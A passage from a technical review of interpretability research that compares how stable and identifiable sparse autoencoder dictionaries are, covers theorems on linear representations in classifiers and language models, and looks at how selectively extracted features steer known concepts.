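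The two groups also disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between Top-K SAEs than between SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Top-K had an advantage in Song and colleagues' artificial test because exactly three atoms were active each time, so K could be set to match. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and it probably varies from token to token.

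### Changing the size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes to test whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features. They moved individual atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. Some atoms could replace similar ones in the smaller SAE. Others improved its reconstructions when added, so the smaller SAE must have lacked the information they captured.

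Even if a larger dictionary is closer to the complete list, its atoms may not be basic. This was tested by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first instead of on activations. Atoms of the large SAE often broke down into combinations of atoms like those of a smaller SAE. The atom for red hearts, for example, would break down into "red" and "heart".

Stitching gives strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The meta-SAE's results depend more on interpretation, because it is trained to find sparse combinations, just as the original SAE was. A direction can be written as a sum even if the network doesn't build it that way. Still, if neither small nor large dictionaries contain the basic units, agreement between runs of one size wouldn't show that the size is right.

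### Keeping atoms close to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, try to make dictionaries more stable by limiting where atoms can lie. An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere in the activation space, even far from any real activation. In an archetypal SAE, every atom is a weighted average of real activations:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j, \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

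Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would take too much computation, so the $a_j$ are 32,000 cluster centres, which Fel and colleagues compute beforehand and keep fixed. A relaxed version lets each atom move a small distance from its average.

They tested this on DINOv2, an image model, by training each SAE four times with different seeds.

| | Top-K SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE | Convex non-negative factorisation |
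|---|---|---|---|
| Stability (average similarity of matched atoms) | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Variation accounted for | 89.5% | 89.3% | 55.5% |
| Largest similarity between two atoms | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE was as stable as the older factorisation method and reconstructed activations almost as well as the Top-K SAE. Its atoms were also closer to the directions that image classifiers use to recognise their classes. On ConvNeXt, another image model, the average similarity between each class direction and its nearest atom rose from 0.17 to 0.56 with the largest dictionary.

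Some of the stability may come from the starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each atom starts at a different cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres start with the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about an earlier study that matched features across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, because all its SAEs started from the same random seed. To measure the constraint's own effect, one would have to compute new cluster centres for each run or give the Top-K SAEs a common start too.

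The last row of the table is also a concern, because two atoms with a similarity of 0.97 are almost interchangeable, and a small change in an activation can shift weight from one to the other. The archetypal constraint makes the atoms more reproducible but doesn't rule out such pairs.

### Making the codes reproducible too

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows that even a perfectly stable dictionary can give unstable codes. For example, a dictionary might contain four atoms in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1.4, 1.4) equals 1.4 times the first atom plus 1.4 times the second, but also the sum of the other two. Both codes have two active atoms and no error, so the Top-K SAE objective does not favor either. Two runs could learn exactly these atoms and still encode the same input with no active atoms in common.

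Nelson and colleagues therefore want independent runs to agree on both atoms and codes, up to order and sign. They make three changes to the Top-K SAE:

- The encoder keeps the $k$ largest weights by absolute value, so weights can be negative and the dictionary doesn't need separate atoms for opposite directions.
- An extra penalty discourages overlap between atoms that compete to describe the same input. For the set $S$ of the $2k$ atoms with the largest readings, the penalty is

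$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \neq j \in S} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2.$$

- In one version, the encoder takes five steps instead of one.

The penalty targets a weaker form of the restricted isometry property, which only has to hold for combinations of atoms that occur in the data. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with this property must have nearly the same atoms and codes if their reconstruction errors are small enough and the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of atoms. For example, no two atoms can occur together every time. While checking the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, they found that one of their assumptions about the variety of the codes was too weak, and they strengthened it.

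They then trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active at a time, on artificial data, Pythia-160M and DINOv2. In the table, "atoms" is the average similarity of matched atoms. "Codes" is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| | Artificial: atoms | Artificial: codes | Pythia: atoms | Pythia: codes | DINOv2: atoms | DINOv2: codes |
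|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K SAE | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Negative weights | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Overlap penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

On the artificial data, the full method gave almost identical results every time. But these data suited the method, because they were exact sparse sums with both positive and negative weights, which an ordinary Top-K SAE can't represent efficiently.

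The results on real networks were mixed. On Pythia, two runs of the Top-K SAE shared about 23 of their 40 active atoms for a typical token. Allowing negative weights raised that to about 31, but the overlap penalty lowered it again. The five-step encoder had the smallest reconstruction errors on both networks but the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training has trouble finding the best solution, though they also consider that their SAEs may be too small.

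### Does a useful dictionary have to be stable?

Song and colleagues argue that consistency between training runs matters. If every run produces new features, someone has to describe them all again, and other researchers can't replicate findings about a particular feature. Squires and Ravikumar add that changing what seems to be the same concept in two SAEs can change the network's activations in different ways. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for some uses, since two SAEs that imply different mechanisms can't both be correct.

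That last argument is too strong. "Red" plus "heart" and "red heart" are both accurate descriptions of the same activation. They conflict only if someone claims that one of them is how the network itself divides the activation. Paulo and Belrose would give up that claim and treat a dictionary as one useful way of dividing the activation space. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers either to look for basic units by other methods or to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

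How much stability matters depends on the claim. An engineer who wants to detect one kind of request can keep a single dictionary, test the relevant atom on labelled examples and ignore what another seed would have produced. Stability matters more for claims that something is absent. If an SAE has no feature for deception, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent deception, because another run might well have found one.

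Greater stability didn't make Nelson and colleagues' SAEs more useful on standard tests either. Allowing negative weights gave the most stable atoms and codes on Pythia, but that version did slightly worse than the ordinary Top-K SAE at predicting labelled concepts, 0.906 against 0.909. It also did worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier, with 0.330 against 0.381. (Nelson and colleagues point out that the second test may favour SAEs in which zero simply means that a concept is absent.)

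A dictionary can also easily be stable without being meaningful. Freezing every atom at the same random values in every run would make the dictionaries agree perfectly. Principal component analysis returns the same directions each time if their variances differ, but in the early layers of Pythia those directions were much harder to describe than SAE features.

Even a unique best dictionary could be misleading, because it would be best only according to the training objective. If the sparsity penalty caused the same feature absorption in every run, the dictionary would be reproducible, but its "dog" atom would still fail to respond to Labradors.

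## Can guarantees from causal representation learning apply to a pretrained network?

Even if every training run produced the same dictionary, that dictionary would describe only the network's activations. Its atoms can match the factors behind the data only if the activations encode those factors linearly. The latent variables $z$ pass through the unknown mixing function $g$ and then the network $\varphi$ to give the activation $h = \varphi(g(z))$, and both functions are usually non-linear. But if the network undid the non-linear part of $g$, the activation would be $h = Az$ for some matrix $A$, and researchers would only have to separate a linear mixture, which is much easier. Several theorems give conditions under which training a network to predict makes $h$ linear in $z$.

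### Two networks with the same predictions

Most classifiers and language models end in the same way. The last layer produces an activation $h(x)$, every possible answer $y$ has an output vector $w_y$, and the network computes

$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot h(x))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot h(x))}.$$

In an image classifier, the answers are classes. In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and the answers are the possible next tokens.

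Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two such networks that give the same probabilities for every input. When we divide the probability of one answer by that of another, the denominators cancel, so

$$(w_y - w_{y_0}) \cdot h(x) = (w'_y - w'_{y_0}) \cdot h'(x).$$

If the layer has $p$ dimensions, we can write this equation for $p$ different answers $y$ and put the differences between output vectors into the columns of two square matrices, $W$ and $W'$. If both matrices are invertible, then

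$$h'(x) = (W'^\top)^{-1} W^\top h(x).$$

The matrices don't depend on $x$, so one network's activations are a fixed linear transformation of the other's.

A network's predictions alone determine its activations at best up to an invertible linear transformation, because the output vectors can compensate for any such mixing. The same is true of the linear predictors that Lachapelle and colleagues studied. No theorem based only on predictions can therefore identify individual directions as the network's features.

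The proof also requires at least $p + 1$ answers with sufficiently varied output vectors, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Language models usually have enough answers, since they predict one of tens of thousands of tokens and have at most a few tens of thousands of dimensions. But ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 dimensions in its last layer and only 1,000 classes, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

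Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. For each pair of models, they looked for the linear transformations that made the activations correlate most strongly. The correlations were much higher in the last layer than in three earlier layers. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this comparison, because the four models have different widths and don't make identical predictions, but it does give a reason to expect higher correlations in the last layer.

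### From predictions to factors

Two networks can agree without either representing the underlying factors. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a model of how the data are generated. The latent variables form a point $z$ on the unit sphere, and each class $c$ has a centre $v_c$ on the same sphere. An input of class $c$ starts as a random point near $v_c$, drawn with density proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c \cdot z}$, and an injective mixing function turns that point into an image. A larger $\kappa$ means tighter clusters.

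Reizinger and colleagues prove that if a network minimises cross-entropy on such data, its activations are a linear function of $z$. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models, is the average of $-\log \Pr(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct answer.

Bayes' rule shows why this works. If all classes are equally common, the probability of class $c$ at the point $z$ is

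$$\Pr(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\kappa v_c \cdot z)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\kappa v_{c'} \cdot z)}.$$

This is the formula for the network's output, with $z$ as the activation and $\kappa v_c$ as the output vectors. A network whose activation equals $z$ could therefore give exactly the right probabilities. By Roeder and colleagues' argument, the activation of any other network that gives the right probabilities is a linear transformation of $z$, provided there are enough classes and their centres are well spread out.

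The training labels give only the class, but the class probabilities depend on where in the class an input lies. Suppose three classes have their centres on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and $\kappa = 2$. An input at 0 degrees is 20 times as likely to belong to the first class as to either of the others. At 30 degrees, the first class is about 6 times as likely as the second and 32 times as likely as the third. To get all such odds right, the network has to encode the input's position on the circle.

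The proof therefore depends on inputs that could belong to more than one class. A white heart is a heart wherever it appears in the image, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a network that classifies shapes to represent their position.

In simulations with five latent variables and 100 classes, a linear function of the activations accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the latent variables. This fell to 82.1% with 20 latent variables, and to 65.5% with much tighter clusters, perhaps because tighter clusters leave fewer inputs whose class is in doubt.

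Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify the objects in standard disentanglement datasets. For the white shapes, linear predictions of size from the activations had a correlation of 0.92 or 0.98 with the true size, depending on the type of network. Predictions from the pixels had a correlation of 0.62. For position, the correlation was 0.97 to 0.99 from the activations and 0.92 from the pixels, so the networks kept the position although they didn't need it to name the shape. The theorem can't explain this, because three classes are far too few for a layer with 512 dimensions. Reizinger and colleagues left out factors that wrap around, such as orientation, because a network may represent them on a curve.

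For photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used human-labelled attributes and two networks trained on ImageNet. Linear classifiers predicted most of the attributes from the networks' features better than chance. Some attributes, such as whether an image was unusually dark, could also be predicted from an untrained network or the raw pixels. Reizinger and colleagues note that the labelled attributes are probably not the true latent variables.

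### Next-token prediction

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, prove a related result for language models. They use a model of text from a 2025 paper, in which discrete concepts such as tense, topic and sentiment generate both the text so far and the next token. The concepts may depend on one another in any way. Under three conditions, the activation is approximately

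$$h(x) \approx A\,\ell(x) + b,$$

where $\ell(x)$ lists the logarithm of the probability of every value of every concept, given the text so far.

The first condition is the diversity condition. The second is that the text so far leaves almost no doubt about the concepts. The third is that different next tokens imply nearly the same distribution of concepts, and that the difference between these distributions shrinks to zero as the doubt about the concepts does.

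A single concept is enough to violate the third condition, which Liu and colleagues consider reasonable because most tokens relate to only a few concepts. For example, the tokens "maison" and "house" indicate different languages, so the distributions they imply are almost as far apart as possible.

This theorem also differs from Reizinger and colleagues' theorem in what it describes. The direction for sentiment measures how positive a text is if activations are linear in the factors themselves, but how confident one can be that the text is positive if they are linear in log-probabilities. A mildly positive review and a sarcastic one that might be either glowing or scathing could score similarly on confidence but not on positivity.

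### Sparse shift autoencoders

All these theorems identify the factors only up to a linear mixture, in which one direction can still combine several factors. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, separate the mixture using pairs of texts, without labels for what differs within each pair. In their example, the descriptions of two frames agree on the object and its shape but differ in colour, texture and a judgement of its appearance.

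They start from the assumption that activations are linear in the concepts, $h = Ac$, where $c$ contains a value for every concept. There may be far more concepts than dimensions, so nobody could recover $c$ from $h$ by linear algebra alone. But if we subtract the activations of the two texts in a pair, every concept that stayed the same cancels:

$$\tilde h - h = A(\tilde c - c) = A_V\,\delta.$$

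$V$ is the set of concepts that change in at least one pair, $\delta$ contains the changes in those concepts, and $A_V$ contains the columns of $A$ for those concepts. If $V$ has no more concepts than there are dimensions, $A_V$ can be free of the ambiguity that superposition causes.

A sparse shift autoencoder then encodes the difference as a short list of numbers and rebuilds the difference from them. Both steps are linear, apart from added constants. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of non-zero entries below a limit. (In practice, Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute values, which is easier to optimise.)

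The first part of the proof shows that the code must be an invertible linear transformation of $\delta$ if it has one entry for each varying concept, the changes point in enough different directions, and reconstruction is perfect. Each entry of the code can still mix several entries of $\delta$. The second part, which comes from Lachapelle and colleagues' work on sparse tasks, shows that this mixing makes the code less sparse.

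Suppose the concepts that vary are sentiment and formality. A third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in formality and a third in both. If each concept has its own entry, the code has 4/3 non-zero entries on average. If the entries are instead the sum and the difference of the two changes, both are non-zero for almost every pair, so the average is 2 and a limit of 4/3 on the average rules this code out.

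If every pair differed in both concepts, the average would be 2 with or without mixing, and the method couldn't separate the concepts. The same would happen with sentiment and topic if they always changed together. Having only one of the two concepts change alone isn't enough. If half the pairs differ only in sentiment and half differ in both concepts, the sentiment direction is determined, but we can add any amount of it to the formality direction without making the code less sparse.

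The general condition is that for every concept $k$, the pairs that leave $k$ unchanged must between them change all the others:

$$\bigcup_{S\,:\,k \notin S} S = V \setminus \{k\},$$

where each $S$ is a set of concepts that change together in some pair. Most concepts can still change in every pair. With three concepts, it is enough to have pairs that change the first and second, the second and third, and the first and third.

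Under these assumptions, the method recovers the changes up to order and scale. Each column of the decoder is then a steering vector that changes a single concept when we add it to an activation. If the method were only guaranteed to recover the changes up to a linear transformation, a column could change every concept in $V$.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. On Gemma, the MCC between the learned entries and concept labels was about 0.90 for simple word pairs in which two correlated concepts varied. On existing datasets, it ranged from 0.62 for refusal to 0.82 for biographies labelled by gender and profession, though the biography score varied widely between runs.

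### Do natural text pairs meet the conditions?

The theorem also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously. Many concepts are either present or absent, and then a code that mixes concepts can be sparser than the true one. In the "dog" and "labrador" example again, suppose half the pairs compare a labrador with something that isn't a dog, a quarter compare another dog with something that isn't a dog, and a quarter compare a labrador with another dog. With separate directions for "dog" and "labrador", the code has 1.5 non-zero entries on average. If we replace the "labrador" direction with "dog plus labrador", the average falls to 1.25, so sparsity favours the mixture. If the changes varied continuously, they would almost never match the combined direction exactly, and this advantage would disappear.

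Choosing the pairs is also difficult. They have to be similar enough to keep $V$ small, yet varied enough to separate the concepts in it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that one can pair any two texts from a dataset, which would make the data easy to collect. But two random texts can differ in almost anything, so $V$ could include nearly every concept in the dataset. That might be far more concepts than the layer has dimensions, and subtraction would then no longer remove the problem of superposition. Nobody can directly check whether the pairs meet either requirement, because nobody has a list of the concepts that change between two ordinary texts.

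Researchers also don't know how long the code should be. In the theorem, its length equals the number of varying concepts, but in their language-model experiments Joshi and colleagues gave it the same length as the activation. When they increased the length beyond the number of known concepts, the MCC fell substantially, although steering became more accurate.

### Other ways to separate the mixture

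Rajendran and colleagues showed in 2024 how to replace pairs with collections of texts, each selected for a concept, such as French texts or texts about law. According to Joshi and colleagues, this identifies the subspace that represents the concepts, but only up to a linear transformation, so directions within it can still be mixtures of concepts. Separating the concepts requires, for each one, pairs known to differ only in that concept. Sparse shift autoencoders are meant to avoid this kind of supervision.

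Concept Component Analysis, by Liu and colleagues, needs no pairs for training. It applies a linear encoder and decoder to ordinary activations, with the aim of recovering the log-probabilities of the concepts. A concept that is certainly present has log-probability 0, while one with probability 0.001 has log-probability −6.9. An ordinary sparsity penalty would push log-probabilities towards 0 and so make every concept look present. Liu and colleagues therefore convert the codes into something like probabilities before applying the penalty. They use smoother functions for this because the exact exponential made training unstable.

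They trained the method on 200 million tokens for each of five models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. To test it, they took text pairs that differ in only one concept and trained a classifier for each of 27 concepts. They then compared each classifier's estimate of the log-probability with the learned features. The correlations were about 0.70 to 0.80 for the method and 0.60 to 0.70 for three types of SAE.

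The classifiers' estimates depend on the same theorem as the method, so this test assumes part of what it should confirm. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, Concept Component Analysis often did better than SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. The theorem also doesn't guarantee unique features. Liu and colleagues rely on results about sparse dictionaries for uniqueness, and those results have demanding conditions of their own.

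The order of the tokens is a further source of information. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, assume that the activation at token $t$ is a linear mixture $h_t = Az_t$ of latent variables that follow

$$z_t = \sum_{\tau \geq 1} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The matrices $B_\tau$ describe effects of earlier tokens, $M$ describes effects between variables at the same token, and $\varepsilon_t$ is independent noise. Training optimizes the latent variables to reconstruct the activations while keeping the residuals $\varepsilon_t$ small and $B_\tau$ and $M$ sparse.

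The data determine the latent variables up to order and scale if each variable's links are sparse enough and its distribution changes sufficiently with the past. The data also determine the causal graph if no two directly linked variables at the same token have identical causes at earlier tokens. This theorem requires as many latent variables as dimensions, so it doesn't allow for superposition.

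Song and colleagues chose linear equations largely because more general methods can't handle so many variables. One such method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, while their linear method reached an MCC of about 0.9 on artificial data with up to 1,024 dimensions.

They then looked for a known pattern in legal texts, which often begin with "appeals" and end with "affirmed". They divided the coefficient for the strongest pair of features by the standard deviation of all coefficients, which gave 19.95. This ratio was 0.54 when they fitted a regression to the features of an ordinary SAE. The gap is hard to interpret because the sparsity penalty shrinks most coefficients, which also lowers the standard deviation.

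On ordinary text, they found plausible links in Pythia-160M, for example from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them. Most of their examples come from a version with 3,072 features for 768 dimensions, and the theorem doesn't cover that version.

These links also describe text better than they describe the network. A transformer computes a layer's activation at one token from the layer below, not from the same layer's activations at earlier tokens. Removing the "appeals" feature from a layer while keeping the text the same would not change that layer's activation at "affirmed". The coefficient reflects the tendency of "affirmed" to follow "appeals" in court documents.

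### Does the network use the recovered variables?

The theorems about prediction cover only the last layer, which is why Joshi and colleagues chose it. But researchers often extract concepts from the middle of a network, as Templeton and colleagues did with Claude 3 Sonnet. For middle layers, a linear relation between concepts and activations is still a hypothesis, with some experimental support.

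A factor that researchers can read perfectly from the last layer may have no effect on the output. The networks that named white shapes had three classes and a last layer with 512 dimensions. Their predictions depend only on the differences between three output vectors, so at most two directions in that layer matter. The shape's position could be encoded entirely in the other 510 dimensions. A method that recovered position would then find a real factor of the data, but editing it would not change the network's prediction.

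*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates these questions with the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. A classifier might predict refusals from a layer's activations only because something in an earlier layer causes both the refusal and the pattern in the activations. Editing the pattern might then have no effect on refusals.

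A successful edit shows an effect on the prompts that researchers tried. It doesn't show that they have found the only mechanism for refusal, that the edit will work against new ways of tricking the model, or what would have happened with a particular prompt that had already got past the model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that causal representation learning is still useful because it requires researchers to specify which variations they need to observe before they can call a direction "sentiment" rather than "sentiment and topic".

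## Do extracted features separate and control known concepts?

Suppose one dictionary atom is active mostly on cheerful text. Someone could claim that it tracks positive sentiment, that turning it up makes the network's output more positive, or that one particular review would have been negative without it. These claims need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test the first two directly if they know which concepts each text contains.

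### Three levels of evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in a hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues apply this hierarchy to a network's internal representation $h$ and its output $y$.

| Level | Question | In symbols | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does $h$ help to predict $y$? | $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$ | Probes, descriptions of features |
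| Intervention | Does $y$ change when we set $h$ to $h'$? | $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h = h')) \neq p(y)$ | Removing, swapping or steering activations |
| Counterfactual | Would $y$ have been different on this one input $x_0$? | $y_{h \leftarrow h'}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$ | Needs a model of what stays the same |

Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Elazar and colleagues, which found no correlation between how well a probe detects a property and how much that property matters to the network's task.

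The third level concerns a single run. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we want to know what it would have answered if layer 5 had held the activation it produces for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure is to work out what determined the original run, replace the activation, and then recompute the output with everything else held fixed.

Because a network is a program, researchers can easily find out what it would have output if one activation had been different. They run the same prompt again with the same random numbers and change only that activation. Questions about concepts are harder to answer. To know what the model would have answered if it had failed to recognise the landmark, we would need to know which other activations would also have changed, and swapping one layer's activations doesn't reveal that.

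By these standards, a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) supports only modest claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that low reconstruction error and sparse codes show that researchers have found one sparse description of the activations. A text description that predicts when an atom is active is still evidence of association. Successful steering is evidence that an intervention has an effect, but it doesn't show that the network uses the atom as its variable for the concept. The direction may mix several concepts or change the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

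They also suggest that tasks differ in how precisely a method must isolate a concept. A classifier can work with any invertible linear mixture of the concepts. Steering may need only a group of coordinates that together cover one concept, while editing a single fact requires each coordinate to be separate.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to find out how often papers claim more than their methods support. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provides. For example, a paper might say that a model "encodes" a concept when it has only shown that a probe succeeded. The share falls to 47% if we allow conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These figures are rough, because the ratings came from the language model Claude Opus 4.5, and seven language models that rated the same claims agreed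 only moderately. The figures also concern only wording, so they don't show that the findings are wrong.

### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested the first two levels on sentences whose concepts they controlled. They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could change how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in training by repeating some sentences more than others.

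They fed the sentences to Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. These included ReLU and Top-K SAEs, a design called SpADE that assumes less about the geometry of concepts, and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of sentences. They compared these with public SAEs trained on large collections of ordinary text, and with linear probes trained with labels for each value.

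For each value, such as past tense, they chose the feature that correlated with it best in the training data. They then measured the correlation on test sentences in which the concepts were unrelated, and averaged the results into a mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Unlike the usual one-to-one matching, this version can match two concepts to the same feature.

Probes scored clearly higher than any SAE until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.9. Some advantage is expected because probes learn from the labels, but the gap was generally large. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people who know in advance which concepts they want should use supervised methods. Among the unsupervised methods, sparse shift autoencoders and Top-K SAEs did best, although Top-K SAEs were weaker on positive sentiment. The public SAEs did about as well as the best SAEs trained on sentences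 from the grammar, so a large general-purpose SAE may be enough for simple concepts like these.

When concepts were correlated in the training data, the scores of probes and SpADE held steady up to a correlation of 0.5, and those of sparse shift autoencoders even up to 1. Mueller and colleagues say that the theory behind sparse shift autoencoders predicts this. But that theory requires each concept to change without the other in some pairs, which can't happen at a correlation of 1, so it doesn't explain why the scores held steady there.

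### Many features for one concept

A low MCC can mean either that features mix concepts or that concepts are divided among features, so Mueller and colleagues used DCI-ES, an extension of DCI. It keeps disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (here measured as accuracy, so higher is better) and adds explicitness, which is high if a very simple predictor can recover the concept from the features. Explicitness is one minus the normalised area under a curve of the predictor's loss against its capacity. They did not use the "S", which stands for the size of the representation.

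Different combinations of perfect scores correspond to different levels of identifiability:

| Perfect scores | What can still differ from the true concepts |
|---|---|
| Informativeness, explicitness | Any invertible linear mixture |
| Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness | Order, and a rescaling of each concept that may be non-linear |
| All four | Order and sign |

All the SAEs had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low completeness. Most features helped predict only one concept, while each concept was spread over many features, as expected from feature splitting.

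Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features, to see how many a concept needed. Performance levelled off at around 10 features for most of the SAEs, but for ReLU SAEs it had not clearly levelled off even with 10 to 50. A researcher who steers a single "past tense" feature is therefore usually steering only part of what the network represents about tense.

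### Steering one concept and moving others

High disentanglement suggests that a feature should affect its own concept or do very little, so Mueller and colleagues expected that if steering failed, it would have little effect. They set the best feature for each value to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added back the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct, so that any effect came from the edit. Probes on the network's last layer then estimated how much the log-odds of every value had changed.

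Let $S_{ij}$ be the size of the change in value $j$ when someone steers the feature for value $i$, ignoring its sign. The two scores are

$$\text{independence}_i = \frac{S_{ii}}{\sum_j S_{ji}}, \qquad \text{selectivity}_i = \frac{S_{ii}}{\sum_j S_{ij}},$$

where the sums leave out all values of the same concept as $i$. This exception is necessary because making a sentence more clearly past tense also makes it less clearly present tense. Selectivity compares a feature's intended effect with its side effects on other concepts. Independence compares that same intended effect with the effects that other concepts' features have on value $i$. At a score of 1, the intended effect equals all the unintended effects added together, and scores can be higher than 1.

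The mean scores were as follows, with the correlation between two concepts in the SAE's training data in the second column.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
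| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Mean independence ranged from 0.23 to 0.76 and mean selectivity from 0.25 to 0.84. (The paper's first version, from December 2025, reported narrower ranges of 0.21 to 0.42 and 0.25 to 0.62.) Some individual features were much more selective, scoring as high as 1.29. Top-K SAEs were the most selective in every condition. Stronger correlations in the training data sometimes lowered the scores and sometimes raised them.

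The selectivity ratios make steering look worse than a test of one side effect at a time would. The four concepts have 11 values between them, so the ratio for a past-tense feature sums side effects over nine other values. A selectivity of 0.3 means that the side effects add up to 3.3 times the intended effect, but each averages only 0.37 times that effect. Testing twice as many concepts with similar side effects would halve the ratios, so we can't compare them between experiments with different sets of concepts. Steering generally moved the intended concept in the right direction.

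A feature that tracks a concept may not control it cleanly, partly because the encoder determines when the feature is active, while steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the activation. SAE training doesn't constrain that direction to affect only one concept in later layers. Mueller and colleagues also cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found almost no overlap between the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output.

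### Why additive effects still spill over

Mueller and colleagues next steered two features at once. If steering one feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and steering another raises them by 0.5, steering both should raise them by 2.5, unless the features interact. Adding the separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE, model and concept in the comparison.

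Almost perfect addition is compatible with large side effects. Suppose the log-odds of concept $j$ respond linearly to the activation, with weights $w_j$. Steering along two atoms $d_1$ and $d_2$ then changes them by

$$w_j \cdot (d_1 + d_2) = w_j \cdot d_1 + w_j \cdot d_2,$$

whatever the directions are. For selectivity, $w_j \cdot d_i$ must also be zero whenever atom $i$ belongs to a different concept.

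For example, suppose the sentiment atom is (1, 0) and the tense atom is (0, 1), while the log-odds of positive sentiment have weights (1, 0.5) and those of past tense have weights (0.5, 1). Adding the sentiment atom raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 1, but it also raises those of past tense by 0.5, even though the atoms are perpendicular. Adding both atoms raises the log-odds of each concept by 1.5, the sum of the separate effects.

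Mueller and colleagues infer that features with additive effects, which they call disjoint, occupy separate subspaces. This is doubtful, because the effects of two identical directions would also add up in a linear system. But they rightly conclude that to show two mechanisms are independent, researchers have to change one and check what happens to the other concept in the output.

Additive effects can still be useful, because someone who had measured all the side effects could in principle cancel them, as long as the effects stayed linear and the list of concepts was complete. In the example, steering the sentiment atom by 4/3 and the tense atom by −2/3 would raise sentiment by 1 and leave tense unchanged. Another option is to change the training to reduce interference between features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues report that Miller and colleagues did this in 2026 with a penalty that pushes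 features towards being perpendicular. The example shows why such a penalty can't guarantee selectivity by itself.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences from the grammar are much less varied than the text people normally use to train SAEs. The four concepts are also all categories rather than continuous quantities. The comparison between methods isn't entirely even, because sparse shift autoencoders used the last layer, as their theory recommends, while the other SAEs used the middle layer, where they had done better in pilot experiments.

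The steering results also depend on probes, which may react unusually to activations that steering has pushed far outside their normal range. The steering scores cover only SAEs, so they don't show whether a direction learned from labels would have fewer side effects.

### Comparing SAEs with supervised dictionaries

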